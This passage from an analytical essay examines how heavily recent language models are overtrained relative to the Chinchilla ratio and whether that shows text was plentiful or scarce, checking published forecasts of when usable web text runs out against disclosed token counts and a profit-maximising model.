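For the large mixture-of-experts models, most of the rise in tokens per parameter comes from training on more text. Models with few active parameters have the highest ratios. LLM-jp-4 has the highest in the table, although it was trained on less text than any other model released since 2024 that discloses its token count. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 11 times as much text as Chinchilla but has almost six times as many parameters, so its ratio is less than double Chinchilla's.

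Epoch AI's sample leads to the same conclusion for the period up to mid-2025. When fitted separately, training tokens grew by a factor of about 3.8 a year, while active parameters showed no clear trend. Developers as a group kept active size roughly constant and trained on more text.

The ratios are much lower when calculated with total parameters. DeepSeek-V4 Pro has 23 times as many total parameters as Chinchilla and was trained on almost 24 times as much text, so its ratio of 21 tokens per parameter is about the same as Chinchilla's. Kimi K2's ratio is lower, at 16. These flagship models therefore count as heavily overtrained only if the ratio uses active parameters.

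On the disclosed figures, training text also grew proportionally much faster before the spring of 2024 than after it. Llama 3 came out about two years after Chinchilla and used 11 times as much text. DeepSeek-V4 Pro came out about two years after Llama 3 and used 2.2 times as much. Scout's larger total, which includes images, would make the second increase 2.7-fold.

### One corpus for several sizes

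A developer can reach an extreme ratio without any extra text by training a smaller model, as Meta did with Llama 3. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens each for the models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and 15.6 trillion for the one with 405 billion. The smallest model therefore had about 1,875 tokens per parameter, the middle one 214 and the largest 39, a difference of almost 50 times between the smallest and the largest.

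The three models were not trained on exactly the same text. According to Meta's model card, the data for the 8-billion-parameter model ended in March 2023 and the data for the 70-billion-parameter model ended in December 2023. But both datasets had more than 15 trillion tokens. Meta had to assemble a corpus of that size for its flagship anyway.

Meta overtrained the small models deliberately because smaller models are cheaper to run, the same reason as for the first LLaMA models. *Introducing Meta Llama 3* (Meta, 2024) puts the Chinchilla-optimal amount of training data for 8 billion parameters at about 200 billion tokens. By that estimate, the overtraining factor is 75, compared with 94 under the 20-to-1 rule.

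The flagship's 405 billion parameters, by contrast, were approximately compute-optimal for its budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Meta's own scaling laws. Under the 20-to-1 rule, its overtraining factor is 1.9. At exactly 20 tokens per parameter, the same budget would have trained a model with about 560 billion parameters on 11.2 trillion tokens. Overtraining therefore added at most about 4.4 trillion tokens to the text needed for the whole Llama 3 family, all of it due to the largest model, which has the fewest tokens per parameter.

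Once a developer has the text, training a small model on more of it takes only more computing time. Meta's model card lists 1.3 million chip-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model, about a fifth of the 6.4 million for the 70-billion-parameter one.

Other developers reuse text in the same way. DeepSeek trained V4 Flash on 32 trillion tokens and V4 Pro on 33 trillion, although Pro has almost four times as many active parameters. The LLM-jp team used 10.5 trillion tokens to train both the model in the table and a dense model with 8.59 billion parameters, giving the dense model a ratio of 1,222. The most extreme example is Alibaba's Qwen3 family, whose smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter by Tramel's count.

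Meta broke this pattern with Llama 4, training Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and the larger Maverick, with 400 billion total parameters, on about 22 trillion. Both have 17 billion active parameters, so the difference in tokens per active parameter (2,353 for Scout and 1,294 for Maverick) comes entirely from the amount of data. Scout is also the clearest case of a model being trained on more data than a larger related model.

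### Missing token counts

Open-weight developers do not always disclose their token counts either. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, it gave the total size, 2.8 trillion parameters, but not the number of active parameters or the amount of training data (Kimi, 2026). The model uses 16 of its 896 experts, or blocks of parameters, for each token. That fraction of the total would be about 50 billion active parameters, and the true number should be higher because some parts of the network process every token. To match Kimi K2's ratio of 484 tokens per active parameter, Moonshot would have needed at least 24 trillion tokens.

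Evidence about the closed models is even more limited. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That makes it plausible that closed-model developers use at least comparable amounts of data, but similar performance can come from very different combinations of text, model size and later training.

Some commentators assume much higher ratios. Dwarkesh Patel, in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, puts frontier models at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, or 2,000 tokens per parameter. Reiner Pope had reached the same factor by guesswork in an interview with Patel. Scout, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and LLM-jp-4 are all above 2,000, but none has more than 17 billion active parameters. A model with 100 billion, the size Pope assumed, would need 200 trillion tokens to reach that ratio, five times the largest count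 in the table.

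## The view that overtraining brings text exhaustion forward

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters at 100 times the Chinchilla ratio would require two-thirds of the usable public text that Epoch AI estimated existed in 2024. If the largest models reach such ratios, developers should run short of text sooner. In the June 2024 revision of their forecast, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the largest training dataset would match the stock of text in about 2028 if developers kept to the Chinchilla ratio, in 2027 if they overtrained their largest models by a factor of 5, and in 2025 if they overtrained them by a factor of 100.

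The dates depend mainly on how much text exists and how fast training datasets grow. Given an overtraining factor, a line or two of arithmetic gives the shift in the dates. The factor itself is much harder to predict, and the team estimated it using a small economic model with assumed inputs.

### The stock of usable text

The team first estimated the number of web pages in Google's index from word frequencies. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million pages containing it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The team did this with 100 words, from common to rare, and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text for training, has 75 billion unique addresses. The text in the index comes to about 510 trillion tokens,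 or roughly 2,000 per page.

To get from this raw total to the effective stock, Villalobos and colleagues first filter out text that is too poor to train on. They then raise the total to allow for repetition, because *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that up to four passes over the same text work almost as well as new text. They estimate that repetition multiplies the stock by 2 to 5, and they put the result at 300 trillion tokens. The effective stock therefore corresponds to only 60 to 150 trillion unique tokens, which implies that the filter keeps between 12% and 29% of the raw text.

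The 90% interval for the stock spans a factor of ten, and several uncertainties justify that width. The estimate may be too high, because Google's public search page shows only about half as many results as the data feed the team used. It may also be too low, because the method may be biased towards English. If the true English share of the web is 20% instead of 45%, the estimate should be 2.25 times higher. The team also found no steady growth in Google's index over the past decade, even though the number of internet users has grown. Broken links may offset new pages, or Google may hold the index at a fixed size.

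The stock excludes private text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging apps each hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens. Including both could raise the raw total to 3,000 trillion and delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. But training on private messages would violate users' privacy, and the text is probably of lower quality. It also belongs to several competing companies, so no single developer is likely to get all of it.

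### How fast training datasets grow

The team projected demand in two ways. The first extends the historical trend, in which the datasets used to train notable language models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. The second converts a forecast of compute for the largest training run into an amount of text at 20 tokens per parameter, using D = √(20C/6). Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra each took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. For that much compute, the formula gives about 13 trillion tokens, close to the 15 trillion for Llama 3.

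The historical and compute-based projections stay close until about 2030. After that the compute-based one falls behind because it allows for limits on chip production, electricity and spending. At a constant 20 tokens per parameter, datasets can keep growing 2.4-fold a year only if compute grows 5.8-fold a year. The team thought the historical projection was hard to reconcile with reasonable assumptions about compute, but gave the two equal weight, averaging their probability distributions for the size of the largest dataset in each year.

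Comparing this demand with the stock gives a median exhaustion date of 2028 and an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. By 2028 the stock would have grown to about 400 trillion tokens. A compute-optimal run on all of it would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, a thousand times the estimate for GPT-4's training run.

The median is easy to reproduce. If training datasets grow by a factor of 2.4 a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, they reach 400 trillion tokens 3.75 years later, in January 2028. By the same calculation, developers would reach a stock of 100 trillion tokens in mid-2026 and one of 1,000 trillion in early 2029. Tenfold uncertainty about how much text exists therefore shifts the date by only 2.6 years, so most of the interval after 2029 must come from uncertainty about demand.

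The team had projected much earlier dates in *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022). They expected developers to exhaust high-quality text in early 2024 on the compute-based projection and in mid-2024 on the historical one. They assumed that this text was a roughly even mix of web pages and curated collections, such as books and scientific papers, and totalled about 10 trillion tokens. By 2024 they had seen evidence that carefully filtered web text can outperform curated collections, which raised their estimate of the stock fivefold, and that training on repeated data works, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

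In April 2024, Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens passed the 2022 forecast's estimate of 10 trillion for the stock of usable text, almost exactly when the forecast had predicted. The forecast was about right on the size of datasets but underestimated how much text was good enough to use. Raising the estimated stock thirtyfold delayed the predicted exhaustion date by only four years.

### What overtraining does to the date

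Since overtraining by a factor of k takes √k times as much text at constant compute, the demand curve reaches any given stock earlier by

shift in years = log₁₀(√k) / 0.38

Overtraining by a factor of 5 brings exhaustion forward by 11 months, since √5 is 2.24, or 0.35 orders of magnitude. A factor of 100 brings it forward by 2.6 years, since √100 is 10, a full order of magnitude. Counting back from early 2028 gives early 2027 and mid-2025, in line with the published dates. The last column of the table assumes a stock of 400 trillion tokens.

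| Overtraining factor | Text for a given training budget | Shift | Published date | Training compute at exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 times | none | 2028 | 4.8 × 10²⁸ |
| 5 | 2.24 times | 11 months | 2027 | 9.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 100 | 10 times | 2.6 years | 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁶ |

For an overtraining factor of 5, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that text runs out at about 6 × 10²⁷ operations, while the simple formula gives nearly 10²⁸. Their figure corresponds to a dataset of about 316 trillion tokens, so they seem to have used a stock of text closer to its 2024 size. The difference equals about three months of growth in compute.

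Overtraining by a factor of 100 is a much more demanding assumption. At the compute Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, it would mean training a model with about 65 billion parameters on 129 trillion tokens, ten times as many tokens as the Chinchilla ratio implies. That is more than three times Llama 4 Scout's training token count, which is the largest any developer has disclosed.

The shift is also longer when compute grows more slowly. If compute for the largest runs grows fourfold a year, datasets at a constant ratio only double each year, and the shifts become 14 months and 3.3 years.

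The published dates are also not directly comparable. The 2028 median combines both demand projections, while the overtraining scenarios use only the compute-based one. Under the three scaling policies in the team's chart, the stock runs out between 2025 and 2030. The 2030 date presumably belongs to the policy with almost no overtraining, in which case a like-for-like comparison would show overtraining by a factor of 5 bringing exhaustion forward by about three years instead of one. The team describes the effect as modest. *Position*, the version for the 2024 ICML machine-learning conference, says exhaustion comes "slightly earlier" if developers overtrain, and the full paper's conclusion says one or two years earlier.

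An 11-month shift is small compared with the uncertainty in the stock of text. The possible correction for the English share of the web, a factor of 2.25, would almost exactly cancel the shift. Overtraining by a factor of 100 changes the date as much as a stock one tenth of the estimate would.

### A developer that maximises profit

The factors of 5 and 100 come from an appendix in which the team asks how a profit-maximising developer would split its compute. The developer chooses the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the price P of each inference token, and sells I inference tokens. It has a total compute budget C₀ for training and inference together:

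maximise I(P − 2N) − 6ND, subject to 6ND + 2NI = C₀

Each token brings in P and costs 2N to produce, and training costs 6ND. Demand depends on quality and price:

I = I₀ × R^(−r) × P^(−h)

R is the reducible loss, the sum of the size and text penalties. The constants in R come from the corrected Chinchilla law of Besiroglu and colleagues. I₀ sets the size of the market. The exponent r (not the ratio of tokens to parameters, which used the same letter earlier) measures how strongly customers respond to quality. With r at 7, cutting the reducible loss by 10% roughly doubles demand. The exponent h measures how strongly customers respond to price. With h at 2, halving the price quadruples demand and so doubles the developer's revenue.

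The team had no measurements of either exponent, so it chose both by argument. It set h above 1 because, for most goods, customers spend less in total when the price rises. For r, it reasoned that a developer should earn more by training with more compute. The reducible loss of a compute-optimal model falls roughly as C^(−0.15), so revenue keeps up with training costs only if r is at least 1/0.15, or about 7. The 0.15 matches the original 2022 constants. The corrected constants give 0.18, which lowers the minimum r to about 5.6.

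The team reports results for three pairs of exponents. With r = 7 and h = 1.1, the developer stays very close to the Chinchilla ratio. With r = 7 and h = 2, it overtrains by a factor of about 5. With r = 10 and h = 2.4, overtraining increases with training compute and reaches a factor of about 100 at 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

These policies determine whether a developer runs out of compute or text first. In the team's example, a developer has 10²⁷ operations and 100 trillion tokens. Using all that text at the Chinchilla ratio would take 3 × 10²⁷ operations, so compute runs out first. At an overtraining factor of 5, it would take only 6 × 10²⁶, so text runs out first. The limit switches from compute to text at 60 tokens per parameter, an overtraining factor of 3.

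Like Sardana and colleagues' formula, the model leaves out the price of text, so it does not cover what a developer would do once new text became scarce. A developer could also undertrain at that point, which the team treats separately.

### How much depends on the assumed exponents

The published equations do not reproduce the factor of 100. Since the total budget is fixed, maximising profit is the same as maximising revenue, I × P. Solving the demand function for P, substituting it into revenue and taking logarithms leaves a simpler problem:

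maximise s × ln I − ln R, where s = (h − 1)/r

The two exponents matter only through s. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the condition for the best split between parameters and text:

αA/N^α − βB/D^β = sR

If s is zero, this is the Chinchilla condition. As s rises, the best model has fewer parameters and more training tokens. The same condition follows if the developer can buy as much compute as it wants.

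The exponents that are supposed to give factors of 5 and 100 have almost the same s. The table shows the factors calculated from the condition at 5 × 10²⁵ operations with the corrected constants.

| r | h | s | Factor reported | Factor from the equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.1 | 0.014 | about 1 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.143 | about 5 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.140 | about 100 | 8.6 |

The factors from the equations also barely change with compute, whereas the team reports that the largest one rises. Its chart must therefore depend on something the equations leave out, perhaps different exponents or an additional constraint. The result for h = 1.1 holds up. The result for h = 2 is of the right order, though a factor of 9.1 would bring exhaustion forward by 15 months instead of 11. The published model does not support the date of 2025.

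Even if the exponents were correct, the answer would be very sensitive to them. With r fixed at 7, plausible-looking values of h cover the whole range from no overtraining to a factor of 100:

| h | Increase in use when the price halves | Overtraining factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.1 times | 1 |
| 1.8 | 3.5 times | 5 |
| 2 | 4 times | 9 |
| 2.7 | 6.5 times | 100 |

The factor also depends on r, the exponent for quality. With h at 2, lowering r from 7 to the corrected minimum of 5.6 raises the factor from 9 to about 19. In the team's equations, a higher r reduces overtraining, because customers who care more about quality give the developer a reason to train a larger model. This contradicts the team's statement that higher values of both exponents favour overtraining.

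In the profit-maximising model, neither the size of the market nor the cost of each inference operation affects the best ratio. In the calculations by Sardana and colleagues, heavy use and expensive inference were the main reasons to overtrain, because the developer had to serve a given number of tokens at a given quality. A profit-maximising developer can instead raise its price and serve fewer tokens, or respond to a larger market by training a larger model on more text. Real developers are probably somewhere between these cases. Because the profit-maximising model omits the usual motive for overtraining, it is a weak guide to how much they will overtrain.

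### What has since been measured

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) have since estimated how sensitive demand is to price in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often host the same open model at different prices, so they could compare demand for identical models on the same day. In their most demanding specification, a 1% higher price was associated with 1.11% less use.

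That is almost exactly the value of h at which the profit model implies no overtraining. The standard error is 0.22, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. At the top of this range, with r at 7, the overtraining factor would be about 3. If h is below 1, the model breaks down, because the developer could always increase its revenue by raising the price.

The estimate may overstate the relevant price sensitivity, which is the one that a model's developer faces. It measures how customers move between hosts of one model, which should be easier than switching models or doing without. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically. But the estimate comes from day-to-day price changes, and companies may take months to build products around a cheaper model. Demirer and colleagues accept that demand could respond much more strongly over longer periods, which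 would raise h.

Prices are another way to check the value of h. A developer that faces this demand function and has no fixed compute budget charges h/(h − 1) times its running cost, which is 11 times cost when h is 1.1 and twice cost when h is 2. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) finds that two Llama 3 models are priced at less than twice the cost of renting the chips, which would imply an h above 2.

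But those sellers host models that Meta trained and gave away, and they compete with others offering the same product. Developers of closed models have more freedom to set prices. Demirer and colleagues find that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. Closed developers therefore charge around ten times as much as the hosts, which would fit an h near 1.1 better than one of 2 if running costs are similar. Outsiders cannot check those costs, though, and customers may be paying for qualities that benchmarks don't measure.

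On balance, the measurements weakly favour the low end of the team's range. Many developers clearly do overtrain, but the measurements suggest that their reasons for doing so lie outside this model. If so, the model cannot predict how far overtraining will go.

### Why the headline forecast assumes optimal training

Villalobos and colleagues call a factor of 5 "a reasonable choice" for developers, but their main forecast assumes compute-optimal training because they are mostly interested in the most capable models a given training budget can produce. They also observe that developers normally reserve heavy overtraining for smaller models, as Meta did with Llama 3.

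The team attributes this pattern to how much developers lose by overtraining near the limit of available compute. Overtraining by a factor of 10 at Gopher's compute budget, for instance, wastes about 40% of it. A developer can easily accept that loss on a small model, but on its largest run the loss could amount to a large part of its lead over competitors.

The exhaustion date depends only on the largest dataset, so the 2027 scenario requires developers to overtrain their largest models by a factor of 5 from 2025 onwards, however heavily they overtrain smaller ones. If the factor for the largest models is 2, exhaustion comes less than five months earlier, a change that would hardly show in a forecast in whole years.

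## The view that overtraining shows text was not scarce

Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, a model with 34 billion parameters would match its loss with 640 billion tokens and less than a fifth of the training compute. Meta instead used 23 times as much text to get a model about a quarter of the size. On this view, a company short of text would be unlikely to make that trade, so overtraining is a sign that text was not scarce in 2024.

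Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, which infers how much people value things from their choices. A developer that keeps choosing to train a smaller model on more text, rather than a larger one on less, is treating text as cheap and compute as expensive.

Villalobos and colleagues come closest to making this argument themselves. They explain that overtraining was attractive to developers in 2024 because compute was scarce relative to data. If text became scarcer than compute, they would expect developers to do the opposite and train ever larger models on the same text.

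They also estimate that, with text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, undertraining could bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute-optimal scaling, but would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute. Progress would slow over three to six years and then stop, because making models larger does not reduce the text penalty. Developers have not yet moved in this direction. Every model in the 2022 to 2026 table with a disclosed token count has at least 20 tokens per active parameter.

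Text can be plentiful in 2024 and still run out by 2028, because the largest datasets were growing much faster than the stock.

### What Meta said about Llama 3

Meta's statements from April 2024 help show whether its training runs ended for lack of text or lack of compute. In its announcement, Meta reported that its models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters both kept improving "log-linearly" up to 15 trillion tokens, meaning each doubling of the text improved them by about the same amount. It did not mention running out of text.

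Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was more specific in Patel's *Mark Zuckerberg*, a podcast interview released the same day. He said Meta had expected the 70-billion-parameter model to level off, but it was still learning at the end, and more tokens would probably have improved it somewhat. Meta stopped training it, he said, so that it could use the chips to test ideas for Llama 4.

His account does not show whether Meta had more text to use. Later in the interview he told Patel that the model would keep improving if Meta fed it more data or "rotated the high value tokens through again". The additional tokens he had in mind could therefore have been repeats.

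Compute also explains why Meta stopped training the 70-billion-parameter model better than it explains why Meta stopped training the smaller one. By Meta's reported chip-hours, another 15 trillion tokens would have occupied one of its two 24,000-chip clusters for about 11 days with the larger model, but only a little over two days with the smaller. The smaller model was still improving too, yet Meta stopped all three sizes of Llama 3 at nearly the same number of tokens. If compute alone had decided when to stop, models that need such different amounts of compute per token would probably not have ended so close together, so the size of the corpus seems a likelier reason.

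In the Interconnects newsletter article *Llama 3*, Nathan Lambert drew a similar lesson from the release. He thought it supported the idea that developers should train on all the data they have or fall behind their competitors. If developers do train on all their data, the amount of text limits every run, and a high ratio shows that a developer has used all its text rather than that it has text to spare.

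Zuckerberg doubted that data would run out, but not because of overtraining. Asked about it in The Verge's *Q&A* that month, he pointed to video, which he said models had not yet been trained on, and to synthetic data, which models produce by attempting problems and keeping the approaches that work. Both are substitutes for public human text, and a developer might want them because such text is limited. Business Insider's *As most AI execs scramble for more data* (2024), an article about the same interview, described many technology companies as scrambling for new sources, which suggests that they did not have more text than they wanted.

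### When a shortage binds

Adding a limit on text to the calculation by Sardana and colleagues makes the argument easier to test. Let S be the amount of text a developer can get at the going price. The developer wants a given quality at the lowest lifetime compute:

minimise 6N·D + 2N·D_inference, subject to L(N, D) = ℓ and D ≤ S

A fixed limit is a reasonable simplification because text is cheap to collect from the web but very expensive to commission. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people writing full time would produce about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That comes to more than $2,000 per million tokens.

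Call the amount of text the developer would choose without the limit D*. If D* is no more than S, the limit changes nothing and additional text is worth nothing to the developer. If D* is greater than S, the developer uses all its text and makes the model larger to reach the same quality. The shortage is then binding, and the compute that one more token would save is

v = 6N × [m × (1 + D_inference/(3S)) − 1], where m = (βB/S^β)/(αA/N^α)

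Here m compares the reduction in loss from 1% more text with that from 1% more parameters. The 1 subtracted at the end is the cost of training on the additional token. At the preferred amount of text, v is zero, and it rises as the limit tightens.

The table applies this to two developers that each have 15 trillion tokens and end up with an 8-billion-parameter model. They differ only in how much they expect people to use their models. The figures come from the refitted law, and the preferred amounts of 5 and 40 trillion tokens are illustrative.

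| | Lightly used model | Heavily used model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected inference tokens | 37 trillion | 830 trillion |
| Preferred training tokens | 5 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Actual training tokens | 5 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 625 | 1,875 |
| Overtraining factor | 31 | 94 |
| Unused text | 10 trillion | none |

Both models are heavily overtrained, but only the developer of the heavily used one is short of text. With 40 trillion tokens, that developer could have reached the same quality with 6.9 billion parameters. Its model has three times as many tokens per parameter as the lightly used one, so a higher ratio does not mean that a developer has more text to spare.

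The shortage in this example is real but mild. One trillion more tokens would save about 1.2 × 10²³ operations over the model's lifetime, a sixth of its training compute. Having only 15 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion raises total lifetime compute by about 7%. A developer in this position would want more text, but might not work very hard to get it.

Overtraining does establish a minimum for S, because a developer cannot train on text it does not have. S must be larger than the training-optimal amount for the compute the developer spent. Under the 20-to-1 rule, Meta had about ten times that amount for Llama 3 8B but only 1.4 times for the flagship.

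Undertraining would be stronger evidence of a shortage, since a developer with enough text gains nothing from a model that is both worse for its training budget and more expensive to run. It would still not be conclusive, because GPT-3 and Gopher were undertrained when their developers believed that training a larger model on less text was the best use of compute.

Another weakness of the revealed-preference argument is that training does not use text up. A buyer who burns a lot of fuel probably gets it at a low price, but Meta trained its small models on the corpus it already had for the flagship, so their high ratios are little evidence of what additional text would have cost.

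### Token budgets within model families

Comparing models from the same developer shows more directly whether text was left over. If a developer trained a small model on much less text than a larger one, it could have trained the small model on more without collecting new text. The table's token counts come from *Gemma 2* (2024) and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which describe two generations of Google's open models, and from Alibaba's Qwen2. All the models are dense, and the ratios use their nominal sizes.

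| Family | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 2 trillion | 1,000 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 8 trillion | 889 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 13 trillion | 481 |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 trillion | 22,222 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 2,000 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 4 trillion | 1,000 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 12 trillion | 1,000 |
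| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 519 |
| Qwen2 | 0.5 billion | 12 trillion | 24,000 |
| Qwen2 | 1.5 billion | 7 trillion | 4,667 |
| Qwen2 | 7 billion | 7 trillion | 1,000 |
| Qwen2 | 72 billion | 7 trillion | 97 |

Google had text to spare for its small models. It trained the smallest Gemma 2 model on 2 trillion tokens and the largest on 13 trillion, so it had at least 11 trillion more tokens that it could have used for the smallest. The gap in Gemma 3 is similar, although the token counts for its larger models include images. Google did the same with the first *Gemma* (2024), training the 2-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens and the 7-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion.

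The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and Llama 3 8B have almost the same ratio, at 2,000 and 1,875 tokens per parameter. Google trained its model on a seventh as many tokens as the largest Gemma 3 model, while Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about as many as its flagship. Nobody could work out from the ratio alone which of the two companies had text left over.

Alibaba instead trained every Qwen3 model on about 36 trillion tokens, which gives the smallest its ratio of 60,000 tokens per parameter. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), training began with a general stage of more than 30 trillion tokens. A second stage of about 5 trillion had more science, code, reasoning and synthetic text, and a final stage used hundreds of billions of tokens from long documents.

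A developer might train every model on the same number of tokens because that was all the text available, or because it had compute to spare and found it simplest to prepare one dataset. The smallest Qwen3 model, at 60,000 tokens per parameter, is unlikely to have badly needed more text, but the same budget could easily have been too small for the largest.

### Why small models did not get more text

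In *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)*, Vladimir Nesov expected small models to reach the data wall first, because they take so little compute per token that developers could train them on enormous amounts of text. Yet he observed that the small models developers had reported were "for some reason" not trained on much more data than models close to the Chinchilla ratio. He noted that developers would not have needed larger datasets to train them for longer, because they could have repeated the text they had.

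Later releases, including the DeepSeek-V4 and Gemma 3 families, have mostly followed the same pattern. Llama 4 Scout is the main exception.

A shortage of text could explain why Meta and Alibaba gave models of different sizes equal amounts, but not why Google gave its small models less. Repetition weakens this explanation further, because up to four passes over the same text work almost as well as new text. A developer that wanted 40 trillion tokens could therefore get most of the benefit from three passes over 15 trillion. If S includes these useful repeats, it could be as high as 60 trillion, and the developer of the heavily used model in the example would no longer be short of tokens.

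Compute is not much of an obstacle either. Training the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on all 14 trillion tokens would have taken less than 4% of the compute that the 27-billion-parameter model took, not counting distillation. Only extreme plans require a lot of compute. Nesov calculates that training a 1-billion-parameter model for 60 passes over 16 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ operations, about 15% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

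But a small model should not necessarily get more tokens just because each one takes little compute. Under the refitted law, a developer that minimises lifetime compute and expects each model to process 100 trillion inference tokens would train a 1-billion-parameter model on about 5 trillion tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion and a 27-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion. Most of a very small model's avoidable loss comes from its size, and more text cannot reduce that part of the loss.

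This may explain part of Nesov's puzzle, and the recommended amounts of text happen to rise with model size much as Google's did. But the calculation assumes that the developer chooses the model's size and pays for inference. Google designed Gemma 3 for phones, laptops and other consumer hardware, where the available memory can determine a model's size in advance. It also gives the models away, so other people pay to run most copies. It could therefore make sense to train a small model on much more text than the calculation recommends.

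Diminishing returns probably matter as well. By the refitted law, another 15 trillion tokens would improve Llama 3 8B about as much as making it 13% larger. *Gemma 2* gives low returns as a reason to look for alternatives to longer training, reporting that recent small models needed up to 15 trillion tokens to improve on the state of the art by less than 1% to 2%.

But these returns had not fallen to zero at the 1-billion-parameter model's ratio of 2,000. Google later trained the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model on 6 trillion tokens, three times as many as the larger model, which made its ratio more than ten times as high. By the 6ND formula, the two runs used similar amounts of compute, about 10²² operations each. Google may have set a rough compute budget for its smallest models, but two runs are too few to be confident of that.

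Google's main alternative to more text was distillation, which it used for the two smaller Gemma 2 models and for the models in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*. Distillation trains a model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to many possible next tokens, so the model learns more from each position in the text than it would in ordinary training, where it learns only which token came next.

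The gains from distillation can be large. The Gemma team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens with and without distillation, and distillation raised its average score on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7. In another test, a distilled model with 400 million parameters predicted text as well as an ordinary one with 1 billion.

Distillation also takes more computation per token, because the teacher has to process each one. A teacher with 27 billion parameters uses about 54 billion operations per token, nine times the 6 billion needed to train a 1-billion-parameter student. The developer can save the teacher's output and reuse it, which spreads the teacher's computation over several students or passes. Even so, distillation gives a developer two reasons to train a small model on fewer tokens, because the student learns more from each token and each token takes more computation.

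The Gemma team said it used distillation "to simulate training beyond the number of available tokens". A lack of text cannot have limited the 2-billion-parameter model, though, because it received less than a sixth of the tokens that the 27-billion-parameter one did. Distillation and low returns together seem to best explain Google's small token budgets, while the size of the corpus better explains Meta's.

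*Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest account of a developer turning down text. Alibaba relaxed its quality filter and expanded its dataset from 7 trillion to 12 trillion tokens, but a model trained on the larger dataset was not significantly better than one trained on the smaller. Citing training costs, the team kept to 7 trillion tokens for its larger dense models and used the full 12 trillion only for the smallest, for which the additional training cost little. Alibaba had more text than it wanted for most of its models, but its stricter filter had rejected the additional 5 trillion tokens.

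## The view that good text was already short

Alibaba found another 5 trillion tokens for Qwen2, but they did not improve most of its models. On a third view of overtraining, developers in general could get plenty of text but were short of good, unique text written by people, and their token counts obscure the shortage by including repeated and machine-written text.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known version of this argument in a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024. He compared data to a fossil fuel, because there is only one internet, and said that "we've hit peak data and there'll be no more", according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He concluded that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, would end, though in a news report that Low (2024) reposted, he says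 that existing data can still take AI further.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pre-training grows about fourfold a year.

### Why several datasets had about 15 trillion tokens

Dataset sizes around the time of the talk fit the idea of a peak. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024, DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion for V3 that December, and Moonshot used 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2 in July 2025. At the historical growth rate of 2.4 times a year, datasets would have tripled over those 15 months. By the 6ND formula, Llama 3.1 405B also took about 12 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2. At a constant ratio of tokens to active parameters, that much compute would call for about 3.5 times as much text. A common supply of good text would explain why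 the three companies used nearly the same amount.

But some models were trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Tramel lists 18 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in September 2024 and 36 trillion for Qwen3 the following May. Zhipu AI released GLM-4.5, with 23 trillion, in the same month as Kimi K2. Later developers who used about 15 trillion may also have copied a dataset size that had worked for Meta. The cluster is evidence of a shortage only if the larger datasets contain worse text, more repeats or more machine-written text.

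The amount of good text available depends heavily on the filter. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes DCLM-Baseline, a public dataset that keeps 2.4% of a raw web pool of 280 trillion tokens, or less than 7 trillion. To train on 15 trillion tokens, a developer would have to make more than two passes over the dataset, find other sources or relax the filter.

Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of the effective stock implies a much looser filter, which keeps 12% to 29% of the 510 trillion tokens in Google's index, or 60 to 150 trillion. If only 2.4% were good enough, about 12 trillion unique tokens would remain. This comparison is rough, because cleaning a raw crawl also removes duplicate pages. Still, someone who accepts only the best few per cent of the web can reasonably think that developers had already reached the limit in 2024.

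### What developers say and buy

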